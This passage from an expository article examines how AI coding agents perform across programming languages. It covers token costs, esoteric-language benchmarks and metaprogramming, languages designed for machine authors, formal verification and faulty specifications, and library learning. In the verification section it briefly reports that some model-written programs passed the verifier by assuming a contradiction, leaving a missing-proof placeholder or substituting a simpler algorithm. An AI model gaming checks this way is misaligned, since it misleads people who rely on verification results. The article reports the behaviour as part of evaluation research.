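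ln *T* = *a* + *b*(language) + *u*(problem) + error

Here *T* is the number of output tokens, *a* is a constant and *b* is zero for Python. *u* is higher for problems that take many tokens in every language. For example, an easy problem might take 500 tokens in Python and 700 in OCaml, while a hard one might take 20,000 and 28,000. The differences are 200 and 8,000 tokens, but both ratios are 1.4, so *b* for OCaml is ln 1.4. This method suits the data because differences between problems accounted for 73–97% of the variation that remained after allowing for language.

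| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

The numbers are output tokens relative to Python. Every difference is statistically significant except Gemma's for Java and Rust. Gemma's OCaml figure is probably too low, because 22 of its 100 OCaml runs reached the turn limit, and the analysis counts only the tokens up to that point.

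These ratios describe a typical problem, and total token use can follow a different pattern. An agent that uses 100 extra tokens on each of 99 easy problems but saves 20,000 on one hard problem will have a higher ratio but use fewer tokens overall. Sonnet's total output per solved problem was highest in Python, at 6,099 tokens, compared with 5,648 in OCaml.

Longer programs explain very little of the extra tokens that models generate when they work in OCaml instead of Python. For the three open-weight models (Gemma, Qwen and GLM), the median finished program had 190 tokens in Python and 272 in OCaml, a difference of 82. The median total output was 2,548 tokens in Python and 6,706 in OCaml, a difference of more than 4,000.

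To find out where the rest went, Wu and colleagues tested every program version that an agent saved and classified the work between versions. Gemma spent about 41% of its OCaml tokens on fixing bugs, dealing with set-up problems and returning to old versions, compared with about 13% in Python. Of its OCaml versions that failed, 92% did not compile, so Gemma rarely got to test its algorithm. On one problem, it alternated between two earlier attempts for several turns before identifying the error. Once the error was fixed, the same algorithm passed every test.

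Gemma also wasted tokens in Python. It spent 28% of its Python tokens on tidying or speeding up code, often after the program was already correct. This raised its Python token count and so lowered its ratios for the other languages. Something other than repairs caused Sonnet's extra OCaml tokens, since repairs took up no larger a share of its tokens in OCaml than in Python.

Several models also worked out their solutions in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems. On one hard problem, Sonnet experimented in Python for 23 turns, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt.

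### Writing Brainfuck through Python

OCaml is uncommon, but models are still trained on a fair amount of it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on languages with far less public code. GitHub listed about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python, but only 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98 and 11 for Shakespeare. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning; in Befunge-98, execution moves around a grid; and Shakespeare programs read like plays. The benchmark has 80 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The best models solved all of them in Python.

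No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in the unfamiliar languages, although the prompt included the full documentation. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result in Befunge-98, when it could see the interpreter's output and try up to five times.

Sharma and Chopra first published the benchmark in March 2026. By June, coding agents had changed the picture. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same tasks in four of the languages to six agents. Each agent could run programs as often as it liked and keep its files from one task to the next. It had three submissions per task, and after each one it learned only how many of the six hidden tests had passed. GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, which makes it possible to compare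 its results in Brainfuck:

| Set-up | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Interpreter output and up to five attempts | 5 |
| Coding agent that had to write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Coding agent with a free choice of method | 79 |

The big step from 29 to 79 came from metaprogramming, which means writing a program whose output is another program. A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells and can only change the current cell or move to a neighbouring one. This code moves a number three cells to the right:

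```
[->>>+<<<]
```

It repeatedly subtracts 1 from the current cell, goes three cells right, adds 1 and comes back, until the first cell is empty. If the programmer later needs another cell in between, both groups of arrows are wrong, much like the 8 in the shop's assembly program after someone adds a field. A Python function can produce the same code for any distance:

```
def move(source, target):
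    steps = target - source
    return "[-" + ">" * steps + "+" + "<" * steps + "]"
```

Calling `move(0, 3)` returns the line above, and `move(0, 4)` returns the corrected version. An agent can name cells, reuse working functions and use Python to do the counting. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. Then, although nobody had suggested it, the model wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

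Opus solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck tasks when it wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, but only 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly. It solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, so Python itself was not essential. Opus did better because it could organise the work in a familiar language.

Weaker agents did not catch up when given only a description of the method. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice, drawn from Opus's work, to use a generator, build reusable parts, test them locally, and regenerate faulty code instead of patching it. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of Python helper functions that contained no task solutions.

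| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The most likely reason is that Sonnet could use the method but could not build its parts reliably. Brainfuck prints one character at a time, so to print 870, a program has to split the number into 8, 7 and 0 and turn each digit into a character. The advice was to write such a routine once and reuse it, but Sonnet still had to write it correctly. The library supplied working routines for arithmetic, printing numbers and assigning memory cells. Most tasks need some of these, so replacing one faulty routine with a correct one can fix many solutions. Haiku had the same routines and still could not combine them into working programs. Unlike Opus, it also gained little from more chances to run its code.

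Scores on ordinary coding benchmarks were a poor predictor of these differences. The six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages across the four unfamiliar languages ranged from 11% for Kimi K2.5 to nearly 100% for GPT-5.4.

### Whether training data locks in existing languages

Many people worry that AI will keep new programming languages from becoming widely used. They argue that models write best in languages with a lot of public code, so programmers choose those languages and publish even more code in them, while a new language starts with none and never catches up.

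The extra cost of OCaml and the poor results on EsoLang-Bench both fit this argument, but the amount of training data is a weaker predictor than the argument implies. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java but only 12 of Rust. Yet four of the five models in the study by Wu and colleagues used 18–34% more tokens in Java than in Python, and three of those four used about as many in Rust as in Java. Companies may have trained their proprietary models on a different mix, so this comparison is only suggestive.

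Among the puzzle languages, Whitespace has far fewer public repositories than Brainfuck, but all six agents did better in it. Haiku solved 81% of the tasks in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck. Whitespace has built-in commands for multiplying and for printing numbers, which Brainfuck lacks. Brainfuck's difficulty therefore comes largely from its design, and a sensibly designed new language should be much easier for agents than Brainfuck, even with no public code.

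Much of what a model knows about programming also carries over between languages. Acher and Jézéquel compared how chess engines written in different languages carried out the same kind of search. The Rocq and COBOL versions shared 60% of their recorded design features but only 8% of their vocabulary. A model would not have to learn chess programming again to work in a new language.

EsoLang-Bench showed that documentation alone does not make up for missing training data when a language is very strange. Worked examples can help more when the language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite research in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a very terse language derived from Python.

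Compilers and interpreters give agents feedback to learn from while they work, and the Brainfuck results are good evidence that strong agents can learn this way. A weaker agent may read an error message and still repeat the mistake, as Gemma did in OCaml. Clear error messages should therefore matter more in a new language than in an old one.

Developers can also create the missing training data by having a model translate Python programs into the new language and keeping the translations that pass the original tests. Tests that only compare input and output work in any language, so they can also provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Acher and Jézéquel cite work by Cassano and colleagues (2024) that improved models' results in rare languages by transferring knowledge from common ones. The main obstacle is that the designer of a small language can't retrain a proprietary model and has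 to persuade its owner to do so. Training on translated Python may also teach a model to write the new language as if it were Python, without using the features it was created for.

A shortage of public code is therefore more of an added cost than a barrier for a strong agent, and that cost can be small. A 30% increase would add about $4 to the average Claude Code bill of about $13 per developer per day. A new language's lack of libraries could be a bigger problem. Contest problems and chess engines need very few libraries, but a shop's website needs code for payments, databases and security. Agents working in a new language would have to write that code or connect to libraries in an older language, and someone would have to keep it secure for years.

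## Languages designed for machine authors

A new language with few libraries and little public code needs some advantage to make up for those shortcomings. The earliest languages designed for AI models were meant to lower costs by making programs shorter. Several newer proposals deliberately make programs longer.

### Shorter syntax

Much of Python's notation is there to help people read it. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *AI Coders Are Among Us*, removed as much of it as they could and called the result SimPy. SimPy replaces keywords, indentation and symbols such as `>=` with special tokens added to the model's vocabulary, and it drops punctuation that a parser doesn't need. In this example, each word in capitals stands for one special token:

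```
Python:   if total >= 900:
              report(total)

SimPy:    IF total GE 900 START report(total) END
```

SimPy can omit the colon because START already marks the end of the condition. The SimPy and Python versions have the same structure once parsed, and a converter can translate between them without changing what the program does, so a model could write SimPy while the programmer reads Python.

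Sun and colleagues converted a large collection of public Python files to SimPy and counted the tokens with 14 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for a model. SimPy used 13.5% fewer tokens than Python with CodeLlama's tokenizer, 10.4% fewer with GPT-4's, and between 8.6% and 34.7% fewer across all 14. The largest savings came with old tokenizers, such as GPT-2's, that encoded ordinary Python inefficiently. On the unmodified Python files, GPT-4's tokenizer needed 47% fewer tokens than GPT-2's, a larger saving than SimPy gave with any tokenizer.

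A model also has to learn the notation. Sun and colleagues trained three small models and gave them ten attempts at each of 164 problems. All three solved fewer problems after training on SimPy alone than after training on Python alone. They did slightly better when they learned Python before SimPy, but they also received more training. The best of them solved only 14% of the problems, so the result is a weak guide to current models.

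Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ShortCoder*, avoided special tokens. They wrote ten rules for shortening Python that leave it valid Python. One of them turns the first four lines here into the last:

```
if total > 900:
    label = "high"
else:
    label = "normal"

label = "high" if total > 900 else "normal"
```

They then trained a version of CodeLlama on 828 pairs of original and shortened programs. Its average answer length fell 18.1%, from 198 tokens to 162, and its success rate on the first attempt rose from 47% to 61%. The gain in accuracy may come more from the extra training on programming problems than from the shorter style. The shortening rules are also not always safe. One merges assignments of the same value, so that `a = 1` and `b = 1` become `a = b = 1`. If the value is an empty list, both names then refer to the same list, and an item added through one name also appears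 under the other.

Shorter syntax can save only a small part of an agent's total output, because most of that output isn't finished code. If finished code makes up 10% of the output and the syntax shortens it by 13.5%, as SimPy's does, the overall saving is 1.35%. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens to produce a 1,000-token program would save 135 tokens. One extra failed attempt at writing that program would cancel the savings from about seven such tasks.

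A share of 10% is realistic. For the contest problems Wu and colleagues studied, the median finished Python program was about 7% as long as the median total output. A saving of 1.35% on the average Claude Code bill comes to about 18 cents per developer per day, even if the whole bill is for output.

Agents also read source code, so shorter files would leave more room in the context window. If half of an agent's input were source code, SimPy would cut the input by about 7%. But input tokens are much cheaper than output tokens, especially with caching.

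### Writing out what people leave out

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from his work with agents. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) argues that many modern languages let programmers leave things out because typing used to be laborious. Now that agents do the typing, he thinks longer code is worthwhile if it is less ambiguous.

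One of his ideas is to have functions declare their effects, meaning anything they depend on or change apart from their arguments and result. The clock, random numbers and a database are common examples. In the notation he sketched, a check on the shop's 30-day limit for returns might look like this:

```
fn can_return(order: Order) -> Bool
    needs { time }
{
    return time.now() < order.date.add(30d);
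}

test "too late after 40 days" {
    using time = time.fixed("2026-04-10T12:00:00Z");
    assert(!can_return(order_from("2026-03-01")));
}
```

The `needs` line shows that the function's result depends on the clock, so whoever writes a test knows to set the clock. Without that line, an agent could easily write a test that passes today and fails next month. If the agent omits the line, a formatting tool adds it here and in every function that calls this one.

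Ronacher also wants names that a plain text search can find. Compare these two ways of calling a function from another file:

```
import { total } from "./reports";      (JavaScript)
total(orders);

refunds.Total(orders)                   (Go)
```

The JavaScript file `reports` might just re-export a function that another file defines, perhaps under a different name, so an agent has to trace the function to its definition. Go programmers normally write the package name whenever they call a function from another package, so the call shows which package to look in.

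A third aim is local reasoning, which means that a reader can understand a piece of code without opening other files. Many languages let the compiler infer types that the programmer has not written:

```
let refund = find(order);
let refund: Optional<Money> = find(order);
```

With the type written out, the agent can see that an order may have no refund. Without it, the agent has to open the definition of `find` or run a language server, a program that supplies such information to code editors. Ronacher finds that agents often skip the language server. The annotation adds a few tokens, whereas opening another file can easily add more than a thousand.

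Small changes should also affect few lines, because agents usually read and edit files by line. Some notations forbid a comma after the last item in a list. Adding Italy to the shop's countries then changes the line for Germany too:

```
  "FR",
- "DE"
+ "DE",
+ "IT"
```

If the language allows a comma after every item, the change is a single new line.

Finally, Ronacher wants one command that compiles the program, checks it and reports whether it passed. TypeScript programs can often run even when they fail the type check, so an agent that only runs the program may conclude that its code is correct.

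He bases these proposals on experience. He suggests judging a language by how many edits and attempts agents need for common tasks, but gives no such figures.

### NanoLang and notlob

Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, released NanoLang in January 2026. The language requires tests, has a small syntax meant to be unambiguous, and compiles to C. It comes with a reference file written for language models. In *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, Willison (2026) describes giving this file to Claude Opus 4.5 and asking for a program that draws a fractal. The program did not compile, but Claude Code produced a working version after reading the compiler's errors and the project's example programs.

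The trial is consistent with evidence that examples and compiler messages can partly replace training data. But it involved only one small program, and nobody compared NanoLang with C or Python on the same task, so it shows that an agent can use NanoLang but not that the language's design helps.

Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, took a different route with notlob, which keeps explanation, code and tests in one file. It builds on literate programming, Donald Knuth's idea of writing a program as an essay for human readers. The code itself is in Haskell, Python or TypeScript. A Haskell version of the shop's total could look like this:

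```
#French Sales

Returns are stored as negative amounts,
so adding them lowers the total.

    total :: [Int] -> Int
    total amounts = sum amounts

---
#Tests

##march return
    total [900, -30] == 870
```

An agent that opens this file to change the sum also sees how the shop stores returns, which the agent in the earlier bug fix got wrong. The compiler requires the file to be at `french/sales.lob`, so the heading shows where to find it. Notlob also builds a graph that connects headings, functions and tests. Agents can search it to find, for example, everything that uses `total`.

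Burke leaves experimental evaluation to future work but reports several experiences. While porting a signal-processing library, an agent added general tests without being asked and exposed a subtle bug in the original. In a browser game, however, agents added no such tests, even though the explanation described rules the code had to obey. Putting information in the same file as the code helps only if the harness shows it to the model, and Claude Code often missed the explanation because it tended to search files and display only a few matching lines.

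### Guarantees instead of syntax

José Valim, the creator of the language Elixir, argues in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era* (2026) that a language "for coding agents" that concentrates on syntax merely works around the limitations of today's models. He has used agents to write code in six languages, from HTML to Lean, and thinks that differences in syntax affect them much less than they affect him. He also puts token efficiency near the bottom of a designer's priorities, because models are getting cheaper and context windows are getting larger.

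The agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, which partly supports him, but Gemma's compile errors in OCaml show that weaker models still have trouble with syntax.

Valim's objection applies well to commas and special tokens, which a better model can handle, but less well to effect declarations. However capable a model is, it can't tell from a function's name whether the function reads the clock, so it has to get that information elsewhere. Ronacher and Valim do agree about writing types out. Valim adds that the languages whose types a compiler can fully infer are generally a subset of those whose types it can check. A designer who insists on full inference therefore gives up some guarantees the language could have offered, to save people from writing types.

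Valim would use that freedom to combine several kinds of guarantee. A language can make an invalid state impossible to express, for example by providing no way to create an order without a delivery address. A compiler or proof checker can establish a property before the program runs. The software that runs the program can enforce others, such as that a crash in the payment code does not stop the rest of the shop. Tests can check for remaining faults.

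Such guarantees reduce what a reviewer has to read:

| A reviewer's question | What lets a machine answer it | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program ever add euros to pounds? | A separate type for each currency | Which currency each stored amount is in |
| Can the sales report change the stored orders? | An effect declaration that permits only reading | Whether the report should be able to change them |
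| Is the total right for every possible list of orders? | A proof that the code meets a specification | Whether "French" refers to the delivery address |

An effect system lets the reviewer answer the second question by reading only the line that declares the report function's effects, because the compiler rejects code with any effect not declared there. Without an effect system, the reviewer would have to read the function and everything it calls.

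Reviewing a specification instead of code saves more reading when the code changes often. Suppose a function has 100 lines and its specification has 10, and agents rewrite the function five times. Someone who reviews every version reads 500 lines. If a machine checks each version against the same specification, the reviewer reads only the 10 lines of the specification. The saving shrinks as the specification gets longer or changes more often.

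### How much code agents can now verify

Formal verification means machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. The specification usually has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. Dafny, a language built for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. The programmer adds hints, especially loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, the programmer normally has to supply more of the proof.

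*A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) reported success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, but the tasks differed between languages. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the three languages more fairly by using the same 77 classical algorithms with equivalent specifications in each. Because a verifier can accept a program that does not do what the user asked, they also had a language model judge the accepted programs.

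| Model and test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, verifier only | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, verifier and judge | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verifier only | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verifier and judge | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Some rejected programs included a contradiction as an assumption, from which the verifier can prove any statement, or contained Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Others replaced the requested algorithm with a simpler one that can still give correct answers.

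Later systems have done far better on short proofs in Lean. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5 in a harness that lets agents delegate parts of a proof to other agents. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. The system proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks in VERINA, a collection of small verified-programming problems.

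Ganguly and colleagues then made harder tasks by having an agent write Rust programs and translating them into Lean. The system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. Some of the unproved statements may be false, because the pipeline also generates false statements on purpose. But realistic programs make proofs harder. For example, if the shop stores a total in cents as an unsigned 32-bit number, the total overflows at about 43 million euros, and the proof has to show that this cannot happen.

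Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects, each with fixed specifications, and 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, although it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. The unmet specifications often depended on facts about the whole project, which an agent must discover and prove before using them elsewhere.

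Proofs are also far longer than programs. GPT-5.5's median program in Vero had 65 lines after half an hour, and its proofs eventually reached 1,077 lines. Nobody has to read these proofs to trust the result, but someone may have to maintain them. In one case in *KVerus* (2026), a human expert replaced more than 100 lines of valid generated proof with 34.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, to Lean in six weeks. Like Bun's port to Rust, this is evidence that agents can translate an existing design, but it does not show whether they can create a new one.

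### A correct proof of the wrong specification

Suppose the shop's owner wants to know the largest order of the month. An agent writes this in Dafny:

```
method Largest(amounts: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |amounts| > 0
  ensures forall a :: a in amounts ==> m >= a
{
  m := amounts[0];
  for i := 0 to |amounts|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> m >= amounts[j]
  {
    if amounts[i] > m { m := amounts[i]; }
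  }
  m := m + 1;
}
```

The `requires` line allows any list with at least one order. The `ensures` line specifies that the result is at least as large as every amount. After *i* passes through the loop, *m* is at least as large as the first *i* amounts. When the loop ends, *m* is therefore at least as large as every amount in the list, and so is *m* + 1. The proof is valid, but for orders of 40, 900 and 30 the program returns 901, although the largest order is 900.

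The specification needs one more line:

```
  ensures m in amounts
```

The result must now also be one of the amounts, which leaves only 900, so the verifier rejects the program. *SpecRL* (2026) discusses a similar specification that permits any sufficiently large number. Verification shows that *P* ⊆ *S*, where *P* is everything the program can do and *S* is everything the specification permits, but it cannot show that *S* contains only what the owner wants.

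Models make such mistakes in practice. In one case in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), paired numbers were supposed to have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that rejected pairs only when both numbers were even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 13,716 files in which models had written both the specification and the proof. They checked whether each specification was nontrivial, whether it gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and whether the verifier could prove it equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus had accepted passed all three checks. The true share of good specifications is probably higher, because a specification can be equivalent to the reference even when the verifier fails to prove it. Reviewers also found likely defects in 36 of the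 61 references that looked suspicious.

An overly strict specification is easier to notice because the proof fails. In the KVerus study, the verifier could not accept one proof until an expert added two missing conditions to the specification. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so the error can go unnoticed. A model that derives the specification from the code can also be misled by faults in that code. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), this was usually the reason a generated specification let an incorrect program pass. A person or agent can avoid this particular mistake by writing the specification from the requirements before seeing the code.

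Many specifications also leave out speed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When its developers translated these solutions into Python and ran the contest's own tests, only 6 passed, while 44 exceeded the time limit and 2 the memory limit. Python's slowness explains some of the failures, but agents may also choose slow algorithms because they can be easier to prove correct. In Vero, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one for this reason.

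### Writing binaries directly

If people no longer write or read most code, a model could in principle skip source code and produce a binary, the file of machine instructions that a processor runs. Elon Musk predicted that this could happen by the end of 2026, NDTV reported. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, a blog post by engrlog, quotes a claim from a meeting at Musk's company xAI that these binaries would be much more efficient than any compiler's.

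The nearest evidence on efficiency comes from assembly language. In the chess experiment by Acher and Jézéquel, Codex's assembly engine was rated only about as high as the weakest engine written in a compiled mainstream language. This is only one engine, and its rating also depends on its search method. A model might still beat a compiler on a short routine that takes up most of a program's running time. But a team can have an agent rewrite that routine in assembly and keep the rest of the program in a higher-level language.

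Portability is a larger problem. Processors have different instructions, and operating systems start and support programs differently. A program for three processor families and three operating systems needs up to nine binaries. A compiler can produce all of them from largely the same source, but a model that wrote them directly would have to make each change nine times. If it had an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, all nine would be right only 91% of the time. Valim points out that the obvious remedy is a processor-independent notation and software to translate it, which would amount to a programming language and a compiler.

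Tests would still work on machine code, since they need only inputs and outputs. Type and effect checks would be much harder, because machine code usually doesn't record which number is in euros or which function may change the orders. One can prove properties of machine code, but the proof has to deal with registers and memory addresses as well as sales. The model could also be asked to prove that the binary behaves like a readable program, but that would still require the readable program.

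Agents also have to repair the programs they write. If the shop adds a field to its order record, a compiler recalculates the affected addresses. Without source code, the agent would have to find and change them in the binary. The binary's size could also be an obstacle. If one token covered two bytes, a 10-megabyte binary would take five million tokens, several times the million-token context window of newer Claude models. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, strong agents wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, much as a compiler generates machine code.

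Modular objected in 2023 that few people want to read, review and validate machine code, and asked whether anyone would release an app that handles purchases if they hadn't checked the billing code. This argument has weakened where people review less of the code, as at the company He and colleagues studied. But a shop owner who uses such an app may still want to know how it treats a March purchase that a customer returns in April. An agent could explain this from the binary, but anyone checking the explanation would have to run tests or read the machine code.

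## How systems build their own abstractions

People designed SimPy, NanoLang and notlob before anyone wrote programs in them. A notation can also grow through use. A programmer who notices the same piece of code in several programs can turn it into a function and call it by name. Library learning automates this step. A system collects programs that solve related tasks, finds what they have in common and adds it to a library of new functions.

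### Abstraction as compression

The usual test of a new function is whether it makes the whole collection of code smaller. The system looks for the library *L* that minimises

size(*L*) + Σ size(*p* rewritten with *L*)

where the sum runs over all the programs *p*. Size is usually a count of nodes, the elements of a program's structure, such as a number, a variable or an operation.

Suppose a fragment of 12 nodes occurs once in each of 10 programs, and only two numbers in it differ from one program to the next. The copies take up 120 nodes. If the fragment is made a function, its definition takes 13 nodes (12 for the body and 1 for the name), and each call takes 3 (the name and the two numbers). The total falls to 13 + 10 × 3 = 43, which saves 77 nodes. If the fragment occurred only once, making it a function would take 16 nodes instead of 12. The size(*L*) term therefore keeps the system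 from storing every program whole.

The same rule follows from probability. If longer libraries and longer programs are less likely, the best library maximises P(*L*) · Π P(*p* | *L*). Taking negative logarithms turns this product into the sum above, with size measured in bits.

Shorter programs are also easier to find. With 50 choices at each step, there are about 10^17 possible ten-step programs. If a library adds ten functions and cuts the solution to five steps, the number of candidates falls to 60^5, or about 780 million. A function that shortens no solutions only adds choices and slows the search.

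### DreamCoder's cycle

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) starts with a small library of basic operations and a set of tasks, most of them described by examples of inputs and outputs. It then repeats three phases. In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, while a neural network estimates which operations each solution is likely to need. In the abstraction phase, it adds the functions that best compress the solutions to the library. In the dreaming phase, it assembles random programs from the new library, runs them to create practice tasks, and trains the network on solutions to these and to the real tasks. The next waking phase uses the improved library and network.

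Programs can have a common structure without containing identical code. In simplified notation, here are one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from each:

```
double(xs) = if empty(xs): []
             else: [first(xs) * 2] + double(rest(xs))

minus1(xs) = if empty(xs): []
             else: [first(xs) - 1] + minus1(rest(xs))
```

Both apply some operation *f* to each element, which the function `map` does in general:

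```
map(f, xs) = if empty(xs): []
             else: [f(first(xs))] + map(f, rest(xs))
```

To discover `map`, DreamCoder had to consider equivalent ways of writing each program. There were about 10^14 in this case, and it represented them all in a shared structure of a million nodes.

Later functions in DreamCoder's library build on earlier ones. In the list tasks, it first learned to filter a list, then to find its maximum, then to find its *n*th largest element. With that last function, it could write a sorting program with only five function calls, which it found in under ten minutes. Without the library, the same program requires 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

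DreamCoder also solved text-editing problems from a competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 problems before learning and 79.6% after practising on 128 other tasks. It learned 93% of 60 physical laws and identities from numerical data, after first building operations on vectors and a general inverse-square law that covers both gravity and electric force. Starting from a few operations of 1959 Lisp, it reconstructed `map` and other standard functions of modern functional programming in five days on 64 processors.

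These results are good evidence that compression can find abstractions that experts value. But people chose the tasks, and a set of physics formulas with many inverse squares largely determines which abstraction will be useful.

### What Stitch and LILO changed

DreamCoder's abstraction phase could not handle long programs. In *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) replaced it with Stitch, which builds a function directly instead of rewriting all the programs. Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills its gaps step by step, for example turning `3 + ?` into `3 + a * b`. Filling a gap never increases the number of places where the pattern fits, so the total size of the code it matches is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. If Stitch has already found a function that saves 77 nodes, it can discard a pattern whose matches total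 60 nodes, along with every function that could grow from it.

On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, used less than a hundredth of the memory and usually compressed the programs at least as well. It did worse on some list tasks because Stitch alone cannot learn functions that take another function as input, such as `map`. Bowers and colleagues also tested Stitch on eight collections of 250 programs for technical drawings and block towers. It learned up to ten functions from four-fifths of each collection, in less than 80 seconds on average, and these functions shortened the remaining programs by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6. DreamCoder had found no functions in these collections after hours of running with 256 gigabytes of memory.

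Compression, however, takes only existing programs into account. When an argument has the same value everywhere, Stitch writes that value into the function, because this saves more nodes. If all the shop's past reports were about France, it would produce `french_total(orders)` rather than `total(orders, country)`. A programmer who knew that the shop was about to open in Italy would choose the second. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies this problem in people, who have to form abstractions before they know which tasks will come next. One safeguard is used in *ReLay* (2026), which applies a similar method to analog chip layout code and accepts a function only if programs from at least three independent design groups use it.

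*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combined Stitch with an early OpenAI language model for code. The model proposed solutions, a conventional search tried others, and Stitch compressed the successful ones by moving shared code into functions. At first the functions had names such as `fn_42`, and the model used them badly. Grand and colleagues therefore had a language model name and describe each one based on examples of its use. `fn_42`, which matched any vowel, became `vowel_regex`. The table shows the average share of test tasks solved.

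| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Language model with unnamed functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model with named functions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| LILO (model, search and named functions) | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

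Naming helped in two domains, but when the model worked without the conventional search, it still did better with no library. When the model and search were used together, adding the library gained less than half a point in two domains and 11 points in drawing. LILO's three runs in drawing differed so much that the size of that gain is very uncertain.

The library helped far more when the search did not use a language model. With only the basic operations, such a search solved 22%, 29% and 1% of the tasks in the three domains; with LILO's finished library, it solved 64%, 93% and 41%. This is probably because a conventional search has to build a concept such as "vowel" from single letters, whereas a language model has already learned it.

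### Whether language models reuse what they store

Several later systems had language models write their own libraries and reported higher accuracy. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether the models had used these libraries. One system, LEGO-Prover, had stored more than 20,000 lemmas (intermediate results that later proofs can build on), but only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Another, TroVE, wrote Python functions while answering mathematics questions. In a rerun with 3,201 questions, its stored functions contributed to a later correct answer three times. The researchers then turned off reuse in TroVE but kept the 15 attempts per question, and accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

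The extra attempts seem to explain most of the reported gains. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) found that one LEGO-Prover attempt with GPT-4o cost about six times as much as an attempt by a simpler method without a library. With 50 attempts each on a sample of problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method 23.1%. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) reports a similar result. Plain sampling was originally credited with 12%, compared with 22% for TroVE, but it reached 24% when it had as many attempts as TroVE.

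These experiments used much weaker models than today's. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspected that the mathematics questions had little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already cover. Robot tasks offer more opportunity for reuse because they repeat the same movements. In *SEAR* (2026), Claude Opus reused 202 different pieces of stored code 660 times in total, although final programs in the study used only about a fifth of the modules in a library. Such counts do not show that reuse helped. *LAGO* (2026) makes this point about its own reuse rate of roughly 80%.

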